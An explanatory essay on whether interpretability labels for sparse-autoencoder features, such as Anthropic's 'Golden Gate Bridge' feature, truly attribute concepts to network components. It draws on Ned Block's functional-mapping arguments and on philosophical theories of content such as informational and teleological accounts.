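# Do interpretability labels attribute concepts that network components lack?

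## How features are found and labelled, and what a label claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. The developers of a large language model (a network trained to predict text) choose its architecture and training data, but training sets the numbers the model uses to compute its output, and nobody specifies what each number is for. Researchers therefore have to reverse-engineer the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

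The hypothesis often takes the form of a short name, or label. Researchers have labelled parts of language models "Golden Gate Bridge", "Sadness", "Code error" and "Secrecy or discreetness". Readers can easily take such a label as a statement about what the part represents. To judge whether that reading is right, they need to know how researchers pick out the parts and where the labels come from.

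### Directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted mix of the numbers. The simplest case is a single neuron, which is a direction along one axis.

Most current work assumes that networks represent each feature, or item of information, along a separate direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activations as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, where each $x$ is the strength of a feature and each $W$ is its direction. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman"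 gives a vector near the one for "queen".

In language models, these directions rarely seem to correspond to single neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that tolerates slight overlap between features can therefore represent more than *n* of them.

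Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

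This arrangement makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours even when neither is present. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes this false signal, but also reduces the true one to 0.69. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active together, a false reading of 0.31 still remains. This seldom happens when features are sparse, so the arrangement is still useful. But it complicates naming features, because a feature can appear active on a text merely because other features overlap with it.

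According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the main theoretical question has changed since 2022 and is now how many dimensions a layer needs before a given kind of decoder can recover what the layer stores. For a single linear map to work for every combination of nonzero features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of nonzero features. The rule that each feature corresponds to one direction also has known exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

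### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition keeps researchers from finding features by inspecting neurons one at a time, they need another way to find the directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the recorded activations of the first. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the AI company Anthropic's medium-sized production model.

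Write $x$ for the activations at one token. The first layer of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, $b_e$ a list of learned offsets, and ReLU an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The result $f$ has one entry per feature, and far more entries than $x$ has. The second layer, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original:

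$$x' = W_d f + b_d$$

Each active feature contributes its own column of $W_d$, scaled by how active it is. That column is the feature's direction. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small, averaged over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert w_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, so the autoencoder does best when it uses few features for each token. Without the penalty, the encoder could spread every token across all its features. The reconstruction error is needed too, because the penalty alone would be smallest with every feature switched off. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction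 error. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert w_i \rVert$, the length of feature $i$'s column, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and columns long.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Most of these features did not correspond to single neurons. In a random sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

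The features found depend on the autoencoder used. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even among 34 million features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the data. The team acknowledged that the loss was a proxy for interpretability, which they had no agreed way to measure and so could not optimise directly.

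The loss contains the activations, their reconstruction and the strengths of the features. It has no term for words or concepts, and none that measures what the rest of the model does with a given direction. Training produces a table of numbered columns. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was number 31,164,353, and people named it later, after reading examples.

### Where the words come from

With a few dozen features a researcher can read the relevant texts and think of a name for each. With millions this is hopeless, and language models do the reading. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the approach in 2023, when GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAE features, and their procedure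 is typical:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature is active, and how strongly. They used 10 million tokens.
2. Select examples for one feature. The simplest choice is the set of texts on which it is most active. They used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Show the passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked and their strengths written underneath, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
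4. Store the answer as the label. Neuronpedia, a public platform for neurons and SAE features, gives researchers a place to look up and share the results.

Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. One example feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Its label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

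The same record of a feature's activity can produce a narrow label or a vague one, depending on which forty passages go into the prompt. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top examples often yields a specific label that fails to cover the feature's weaker activity, while sampling evenly across all strengths can yield one so broad that it tells the reader little. They also found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that had no simple description in terms of what the model was reading, but activating it caused the model to produce words related to reputation.

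Later methods try to catch bad labels before they go into the database. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single request with an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the resulting activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) still lists widespread hallucination and over-generalisation among the faults of the one-pass methods. Even a well-tested label is a phrase that a human or machine outside the network has chosen to fit a record of activity.

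### Three claims under one name

The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is unusually good. Templeton and colleagues report that its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge. They also gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in a range of languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature was the most active on average in every case. It responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. When the team clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

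*Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement for the general public, makes three claims that each need their own evidence. It reports that researchers found "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" in the model's "mind" (Anthropic's quotation marks), that a combination of neurons activates when the model encounters a mention or picture of the bridge, and that turning this feature up changes what the model talks about.

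The **activation claim** is that the feature is active on the inputs the label describes. This requires both specificity and sensitivity. Specificity means that the bridge is in the text whenever the feature is active, and sensitivity is the converse. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another model rate how well the label fitted about a thousand activations. They found sensitivity harder to measure and offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check. A label can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active only on apostrophes but skips many of them, while two other features respond to apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "I'll" or "don't".

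The bridge feature's specificity has also been criticised. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes published online, objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that specificity falls as activation weakens, but argued that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. That is a fair reason to care most about strong activations, but the label still describes only part of what the feature does, and readers can't tell this from the name "Golden Gate Bridge" alone.

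The **causal claim** is that the feature affects the model's output in the way the label suggests. Activation records cannot establish this. When Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on bugs in computer code, they noted that this showed only a response to bugs, so they looked for an effect in separate steering experiments, in which they forced the feature up or down. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) also separates activation from causal effect in its tests of neuron labels. One test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, and the other checks whether the neuron is a causal mediator of that concept. For the "reputation" feature in Gemma, the causal claim can be stated simply but the activation claim cannot.

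The **content claim** is that the feature represents, or is *about*, the Golden Gate Bridge. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for interpretability researchers, explains a distinction from philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and the content is the thing outside that it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a neural network, a direction in activation space is a candidate vehicle, and dog heads, curves or the Golden Gate Bridge are candidate contents.

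The essay criticizes interpretability researchers for using "feature" both for parts of the network, which are joined to one another by weights, and for properties of the input to which a neuron responds, such as a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions, one of which equates features with human-understandable concepts present in the input. The double use makes it easy to miss an inference. "We found the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean that the researchers found a direction that is active on texts with a certain property, or that the direction has the bridge as its content. The activation data support the first claim, but the second needs an argument. It is safer to use "feature" only for the item inside the network and to treat its content, if it has any, as something still to be shown.

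Content requires more than a good activation record, mainly because anything with content can be wrong. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on a passage about another suspension bridge. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for such weak activity. If the strength of the activation reflects the model's confidence that the Golden Gate Bridge is present, then the feature is about that bridge and is slightly mistaken on this passage. If the strength reflects closeness to a central example, there is no mistake, and the content is wider than the label, covering a family of landmarks with the Golden Gate in the middle. If the cause is interference from overlapping directions, the activity on this passage is noise and has no content about any bridge. The recorded activations are the same in all three cases.

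Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also uses "representation" to mean an internal entity that stands for something else, not just any pattern of activity. The concept *Golden Gate Bridge* is one of his examples of what interpretability might find in a system. He adds that even a true claim about content would be modest. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and an observer who knows which concepts are active still does not know whether the system believes something, wants it or is merely supposing it. Discussing their own "deception" features, Templeton and colleagues similarly caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

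A plausible label is, by itself, weak evidence that the label is accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points to cases in which plausible accounts of a network turned out to be incomplete or to match nothing in the model. Experimenters can test the activation claim on new texts and the causal claim by intervening on the feature, but the content claim has no such obvious test. When a researcher labels a numbered direction "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception", which of the three claims does the evidence support?

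## Block's objection: how a mapping can make content appear

The content claim is the hardest of the three to test, because a label can match everything a component does and still get its meaning from the person who chose it. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states.

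| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to state 2 | Coke; go to state 1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in state 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

Block discusses functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever has the right causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. To give a crude picture of the theory, he supposes that state 1 is a desire for a dime and state 2 a desire for a nickel. The names fit because it takes a dime to get a Coke at once in state 1, while a nickel is enough in state 2. Block adds that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything. The names "nothing paid yet" and "five cents paid" fit the same four entries just as well, and they don't imply that the machine wants coins.

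Both pairs of names are functional mappings, which assign concepts to the machine's states. Under either mapping, the machine's transitions are sensible steps. The table alone gives no reason to prefer one mapping to the other.

### The argument and its sources

The steps of the following argument come mostly from Block's 1995 textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. Block was writing about computers and minds, not feature labels, and he did not set out the argument in this form.

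1. A functional mapping fits a system if, whenever the system moves from one state to another, the concepts paired with those states are related in a sensible way, as a sum is related to its answer.
2. For some systems, two mappings that assign different contents both fit every transition.
3. In those cases the transitions do not favour either mapping. If an interpreter prefers one, the reason must come from somewhere else, and it may be only the interpreter's convenience.
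4. A component has a content of its own only if that content does not depend on an interpreter's choice.
5. So the fact that a mapping fits, even perfectly, does not show that the component has the content the mapping assigns to it.

Block's example for the first premise, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, is a circuit that adds two one-digit binary numbers. The circuit's physical states follow a rule about symbols, under which '1' and '1' give '10'. This rule matches, entry for entry, the rule for adding the numbers themselves, under which 1 and 1 make 2. Block thinks that this match, which he calls an isomorphism, explains how a device that only handles symbols can add numbers. He regards a good mapping as a real discovery about a machine, and the argument above is consistent with that.

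The fourth premise relies on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. Words on a page have derived intentionality, because people gave them their meanings and can change them. Block writes that we can decide, for example, that "McCarthy" will now stand for Minsky. A thinker's own states have original intentionality, and their contents "are not subject to our whim". When a researcher labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge", the label has derived intentionality, but the content claim requires the feature itself to have more than derived intentionality.

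Block comes closest to stating the conclusion when he discusses levels of explanation. He argues that being able to describe a system in some vocabulary does not prove that the vocabulary picks out anything real in it, since "talking as if there is a joint does not make it so". Whether the vocabulary picks out something real depends on whether it comes with its own laws and explanations, which researchers have to find out case by case.

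The conclusion is about evidence, so the component may still have the content. Block is not a sceptic about content in general. Pautz and Stoljar, in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on his work, describe his view as a "long-arm" functionalism. On this view, what an internal state represents is determined jointly by its relations to the outside situations it represents and its role in producing outputs and interacting with other states. The argument is a problem for anyone who tries to infer content from the internal role alone.

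Writers on language models more often cite Block for a different argument. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour and looks up each answer. It would pass for a person, but Block said it would have the intelligence of a jukebox. Other philosophers named it "Blockhead", and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to describe the sceptical view that language models depend on memorised patterns and shallow correlations. Blockhead shows that two systems can behave alike while working differently inside. The mapping argument is that an interpreter who knows everything about how a system works inside may still have more than one way to read it.

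Block's recent work on AI is about consciousness. His publication list for 2026 includes "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" and "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI". The podcast Mindscape (2026) introduced him as someone who has long argued that consciousness involves more than the functional side of inputs and outputs. That dispute is separate from whether a feature represents a concept, since a feature could represent a bridge in a system that experiences nothing.

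### One gate, two truth tables

Block supports the second premise with an example in which two mappings fit perfectly. The example uses a logic gate, a basic part of a computer. A gate takes two inputs and produces one output, each in one of two physical states, which Block sets at 4 volts and 7 volts. One such gate outputs 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. An engineer must then decide which voltage stands for '1'.

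| First input | Second input | Output | Reading with 7 volts as '1' | Reading with 7 volts as '0' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 V | 7 V | 7 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 7 V | 4 V | 4 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 V | 7 V | 4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4 V | 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If 7 volts represents '1', the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If 7 volts represents '0', the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device computes OR. The first three columns are the same for both readings, and even a complete physical study of the circuit would not show which function it "really" computes.

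Block concludes from this only that people call a device an AND gate by agreeing to assign '1' to whichever voltage plays the AND role. He doesn't use the gate to raise doubts about content, and gates give little reason for such doubts, since nobody thinks they have beliefs about their inputs.

The ambiguity can remain even when many gates work together, because a reversed reading can still make sense across the whole circuit. Block's adder uses an AND gate for the left digit of the answer and an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, for the right digit. If every voltage is read the opposite way, with 0 and 1 swapped, the inputs 0 and 0 give 01, the inputs 0 and 1 give 10, and the inputs 1 and 1 give 11. In decimal, these answers are 1, 2 and 3, so the device now adds its two inputs and then adds one more. An engineer who had been told that the device was built for that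 purpose would find nothing wrong with it.

### The same problem in a hidden unit

A hidden unit is a neuron between a network's inputs and its outputs. Suppose one hidden unit is active only when two earlier units are both active. If activity in the first earlier unit means that a text mentions a bridge, and activity in the second means that it mentions San Francisco, then the hidden unit is active only when the text mentions both. "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a natural label. But if activity in the first means that the text does *not* mention a bridge, and activity in the second means that it does *not* mention San Francisco, then the hidden unit is active only when the text mentions neither, even though the connections between the three units are the same.

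Researchers can find out which case they have by looking at the texts, as the standard labelling procedure does. This relates the unit to something outside the network. The unit's place in the computation would not have been enough to settle the question. In the terms of *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a complete description of the vehicle, including every connection and number, can leave the content open.

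Block also argues that researchers should first map the rational relations among a person's states of mind, and only then look for aspects of those states that function as symbols, because a symbol's function makes it the symbol it is. He thinks it misleading to picture a neuroscientist who opens up the brain, sees the symbols, and then works out what they mean. He illustrates the role of function with a sentence in which a percent sign replaces one of the letters. Readers quickly work out which letter it stands for from what it does in familiar words.

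Researchers often name features before anyone knows what the features do in the model's computation, which is the order Block warns against. The labels may still be correct, but a researcher who has seen only the activation record has not yet used the best evidence for choosing one label over another.

### Walls, rocks and what would have happened

Some philosophers think interpreters have almost unlimited freedom in mapping physical states to computational ones. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so an interpreter can label its conditions at each of six seconds $p_1$ to $p_6$. If the interpreter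 defines A as "$p_1$ or $p_3$ or $p_5$" and B as "$p_2$ or $p_4$ or $p_6$", the rock alternates between A and B, as the automaton's rules require.

John Searle similarly claimed that his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Block reconstructs the reasoning with a smaller program. He calls two aspects of the wall at one moment '0' and '1', and an aspect of the wall a moment later '1'. Under this labeling, the wall has computed 0 + 1 = 1. If this is legitimate, any label fits anything, and finding a mapping that fits provides no evidence.

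Block replies that the mapping has to cover more than what happened. To be an exclusive-or gate, the wall would need states for all the computations the gate *could* have performed. If the '1' in the input had been a '0', the output would have had to be '0' instead of '1', and nothing about the wall guarantees this. Block had set the same requirement in 1978, writing that a system's functional organisation at a given time depends on what it would have done with a different input or in a different state, so a system can have that organisation even if it exists for only an instant.

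David Chalmers developed this reply in a 1996 paper on whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton. Putnam's mapping covers only the conditions the rock actually went through. If someone had warmed the rock slightly, it would have gone through other conditions, which the mapping doesn't cover.

Chalmers also saw that the requirement is weaker than it looks. Suppose the rock contains something that works as a clock, going reliably through a long series of states, and something that works as a dial, staying wherever it is set. An interpreter can match the rock to any automaton that takes no inputs by using different dial settings for different starting states. This mapping also holds for what *would* have happened. Chalmers therefore asked for more structure. The automaton's states must have parts, each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts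 must affect one another as the automaton's rules require.

Searle accepts that an implementation has to support counterfactuals, but he denies that there is any fact about whether the brain is a computer, because its states are symbols only if someone decides to interpret them that way. Block agrees that what a thing computes depends partly on how we interpret it, but he points out that we can't make a rock an exclusive-or gate by deciding to interpret it as one.

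This reply helps to sort feature labels by how they have been tested. A label written to fit forty stored passages and never tried on anything else is in much the same position as Putnam's mapping, because its author chose it after the fact to match a finite record. A label that also fits texts nobody had looked at when it was written has passed a test that Putnam's mapping for the rock would fail. The Golden Gate Bridge label, for example, also fits the feature's responses to other languages and to pictures, which would be surprising if it only summarised some English passages.

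Chalmers's demand for structure is also useful, because labeling a single feature commits a researcher to very little. Block makes a similar point with a toy theory of pain, in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. He remarks that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "Ouch" and two states connected in the right way, which would satisfy the theory but feel no pain. The theory is so short that almost anything can satisfy it. If researchers label a hundred connected features, and the labels also have to account for how the features affect one another, far fewer sets of labels will fit.

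However, the reply doesn't help us decide between AND and OR. The two truth tables cover all four possible inputs, so no untested input remains on which one of the readings might fail.

Block makes the same point with a much larger system. He imagines a wealthy sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances to be functionally equivalent to his own mind. The sheikh can choose any economic quantities, including the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments, to correspond to his mental states, inputs and outputs. He builds the structure on purpose, so the counterfactuals hold. Block thinks the economy obviously still has no mental states. He concludes that a theory of mind has to specify what the inputs and outputs are, not merely call them "inputs" and "outputs".

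### Anchoring the model in public words

Another reply is that the gate is ambiguous because nobody has said what its inputs stand for, but a language model's inputs and outputs are words. Words already have meanings, so a researcher cannot decide that the token "bridge" will mean the absence of bridges.

Block discusses a reply of this kind to a puzzle about numerals. Suppose each numeral stands for twice its usual number, so that '1' means 2, '2' means 4 and '3' means 6. Then "1 + 2 = 3" is still true, because 2 and 4 make 6. "2 × 3 = 6" would be false if '×' kept its usual meaning, since 4 times 6 is 24 and '6' now means 12, but it is true if '×' means "multiply and then halve". If the other operations are reinterpreted to match, the new reading preserves every truth of arithmetic, so someone who looked only at how the numerals interact could not tell whether '1' means 1 or 2.

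Block thinks a functionalist can answer by counting a symbol's links to perception and action as part of its role. People say "two cats" when they see a pair of cats, and not when they see one or five. This connects '2' with pairs and rules out the doubled reading. But then the interactions among the numerals are no longer enough to settle what the numerals mean.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of language for AI, applies a similar idea to neural networks. It argues that what an AI system's states are about depends on the system's environment and the society that uses it, not on computational detail. It describes SmartCredit, a network that processes a woman's financial details, and notes that tracing those details through the network turns up nothing that obviously amounts to an account of content. Some people conclude that there is no content to find, but the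 book argues that they are looking in the wrong place.

A footnote in Block's chapter supports this for names. The name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because generations of speakers connect today's word to the man. Block says that a thinker's internal symbol for Aristotle gets its reference from the public word. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, so a language model's lack of contact with him may not matter much. The model learned from text in which the public word already referred to him.

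Anchoring rules out the reversed reading of the hidden unit. Once researchers know that the first earlier unit is active on texts that mention a bridge, they can no longer read its activity as "no bridge". Anchoring also rules out the sheikh's kind of mapping at the model's input and output, where the identity of the tokens isn't open to interpretation. But only the input and output are anchored. A feature in a middle layer receives activations from earlier layers and sends its output to later layers. Many assignments of concepts to these inner steps may be compatible with the same input and output words.

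### Labels that still compete

A very small network shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be 1 if a text contains the word "bridge" and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ do the same for "tunnel". The network has to output 1 if exactly one of the words occurs. It uses two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $x$ | $y$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
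|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit $h_2$ is active when both words occur. The label for $h_1$ could be "at least one of the words", with any activity above zero counting as yes. The network then computes "at least one, and not both". The label could also be "how many of the words", in which case the network counts the words and subtracts two when both occur. Each label fits every row of the table, even though the table includes every possible input and the inputs and outputs are firmly tied to English words.

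An experimenter can still separate the two labels by changing a value inside the network. With a text that contains both words, the experimenter forces $h_1$ from 2 down to 1. If the unit only registers whether at least one word occurs, the output should stay the same, because the answer is still yes, but if the unit counts words, the output should fall by one. It falls from 0 to −1, so the counting label is better. Block's counterfactual requirement covers this case too, since it includes what a system would do in a different *state*, whereas running the model on new texts tests only what it would do with different inputs.

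*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a systematic search for rival readings of this kind. The researchers trained small networks to compute simple logical functions, including AND, OR and exclusive-or. They looked for circuits in a network that reproduced the target function, and then for logical interpretations of each circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from a logical formula and looking for neurons that could stand for each of its intermediate steps. One network could have several valid mappings, which assigned different neurons to the same step. A language model may leave less room for rivals than these tiny networks, because a single set of labels has to fit many tasks at once. But it also has far more parts to label, and there is a proof that a mapping can be found for any network if it may be as complicated as the interpreter likes.

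Some rival interpretations also fit the results of interventions. In Block's account of the adder, the inputs and outputs of the whole circuit refer to numbers, but the gates inside it deal with numerals, because their method works only in binary notation. In a pocket calculator, some steps may concern only parts of numerals. An '8' on the display becomes a '3' when two segments on its left go dark, and at one level the machine's procedures are about these segments. So even if a system as a whole is about numbers, some of its parts may not be.

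The same question arises for language models. Even if everyone agrees that a model's answers are about the Golden Gate Bridge, a feature inside it could be about the bridge, the words people use for the bridge, or what a writer is likely to say next. The Claude 3 Sonnet feature's responses to Chinese text and photographs are evidence against the narrowest reading, that it tracks only the bridge's English name. Researchers could also test whether the feature activates on passages that describe the bridge without naming it, or on passages that discuss only the spelling of its name.

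Such tests cannot distinguish between two labels that apply to exactly the same texts. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "the writer is discussing the Golden Gate Bridge" differ in content, since only the second is about a writer. But whenever a text is about the bridge, its writer is discussing the bridge, so both labels predict the same activations. Both also predict that amplifying the feature will produce more text about the bridge. To choose between them, a researcher needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content.

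## What a component would need in order to represent a concept

A theory of content explains why a vehicle has one content and not another. Philosophers have argued over such theories for decades, mostly with people and animals in mind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends these theories to interpretability researchers as a way to tell components that represent something from components that merely correlate with it.

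Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. Machine learning researchers often use the term more loosely, for any pattern of activity. Under that usage, every feature automatically represents something, so the claim that a particular feature does is too weak to be worth testing.

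The main theories explain a state's content by the information it carries, the function that selection or training gave it, the way a set of such states mirrors some domain, or its role in reasoning.

### Information

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer's reading carries information about temperature. Informational theories build content out of this relation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report the strict definition of the philosopher Fred Dretske. Given certain background conditions, a state carries the information that *p* if and only if

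$$P(p \mid \text{state}) = 1$$

Other philosophers ask only that the state make *p* more probable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a measure that comes in degrees, called mutual information:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

Here $R$ is the internal state and $z$ is the property it might represent. The entropy $H(R)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the state before learning $z$, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If knowing $z$ doesn't reduce the uncertainty, the mutual information is zero. Yetman counts $R$ as carrying information about $z$ whenever the mutual information is positive, but expects it to be much higher in most real cases.

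Researchers often test whether activations contain information about a property of the input by training a probe, a small separate network, to predict that property from the activations alone. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could then predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

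But a component can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it, yet nobody would say that it represents the ink. A probe may also compute something that the network doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that recovers the list of moves from the model's activations, learns the rules of Othello during its own training, and uses them to work out the board. It would succeed even if the model had no representation of the board.

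For this reason, most philosophers who write about language models also require that the model use the information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call decoding on its own "merely correlational". They contrast it with an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

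### The disjunction problem

Suppose that certain cells in a frog's visual system become active when a fly goes past, and the frog snaps at it. The same happens when an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet across the frog's view. We might naturally say that the cells represent flies and that the frog has made a mistake. But the cells also carry the information that something small and dark is moving, which is true of the pellet. If that is what they represent, their activity represented the pellet accurately, even though swallowing it was useless to the frog.

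Dretske's strict definition favours the second reading, because cells that are sometimes active without a fly can't carry the information that one is present. An interpreter can account for any other trigger by adding it to the content, so that "fly" becomes "fly or pellet", then "fly or pellet or drifting seed". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement formed with "or".

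A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state is active although the thing it represents is absent. A forecast of rain is about tomorrow's weather partly because tomorrow may turn out dry. If a state's content is the longest disjunction, covering whatever is present when the state is active, then the state is never wrong, and calling it a representation adds nothing to a list of the occasions on which it is active.

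Goldstein and Levinstein explain how Dretske allowed for misrepresentation. On his account, a state represents *p* if it carried the information that *p* at the end of the period in which the system learned to use it. If the state is later active when *p* is false, it misrepresents. A language model's training does end at a definite time. But suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature was already weakly active on other bridges in the last stage of training. Then, strictly, it carried only the information that the Golden Gate Bridge or some other bridge was present, and that disjunction is what it represents. On this account, the feature could later misrepresent another bridge as the Golden Gate Bridge only if it was active for the Golden Gate Bridge alone at the end of training.

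### How labelling hides mistakes

Labelling a feature from its strongest activations doesn't address whether its activity on other inputs is a mistake or a sign that it represents something broader than its label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is also weakly active on other bridges. A defender of the label can dismiss every such case as an error, and a critic can take even real errors as evidence of a broader concept, so finding more cases in the activation record doesn't settle the question.

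Scoring labels by how well they predict activity doesn't settle what a component represents. Suppose a household smoke alarm also goes off for steam and dust. "Smoke, steam or dust" predicts its behaviour better than "smoke" does, but it is a worse account of what the alarm is supposed to detect, because it counts every false alarm as correct. Similarly, the label that best predicts when a feature activates may be wrong about what the feature represents, because a label that fits the activity perfectly leaves no case in which the feature is wrong.

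### The function a state acquired

The smoke alarm has a standard of correctness because its makers built it to detect smoke. Teleological theories are attempts to explain how there can be such a standard without a maker. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops is failing at it. If the frog's ancestors survived because these cells helped them catch flies, then the cells' function is to indicate flies, and their response to the pellet is a malfunction.

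*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, reports an argument by Mollo and Millière (2025) that language models meet this condition too. States acquire functions through a history of selection for certain effects, and training is a form of selection because it changes the weights in whatever direction improves the predictions. If training built up a feature because its activity on texts about a bridge improved the predictions on those texts, the feature has the function of indicating the bridge, and its activity on other texts is an error.

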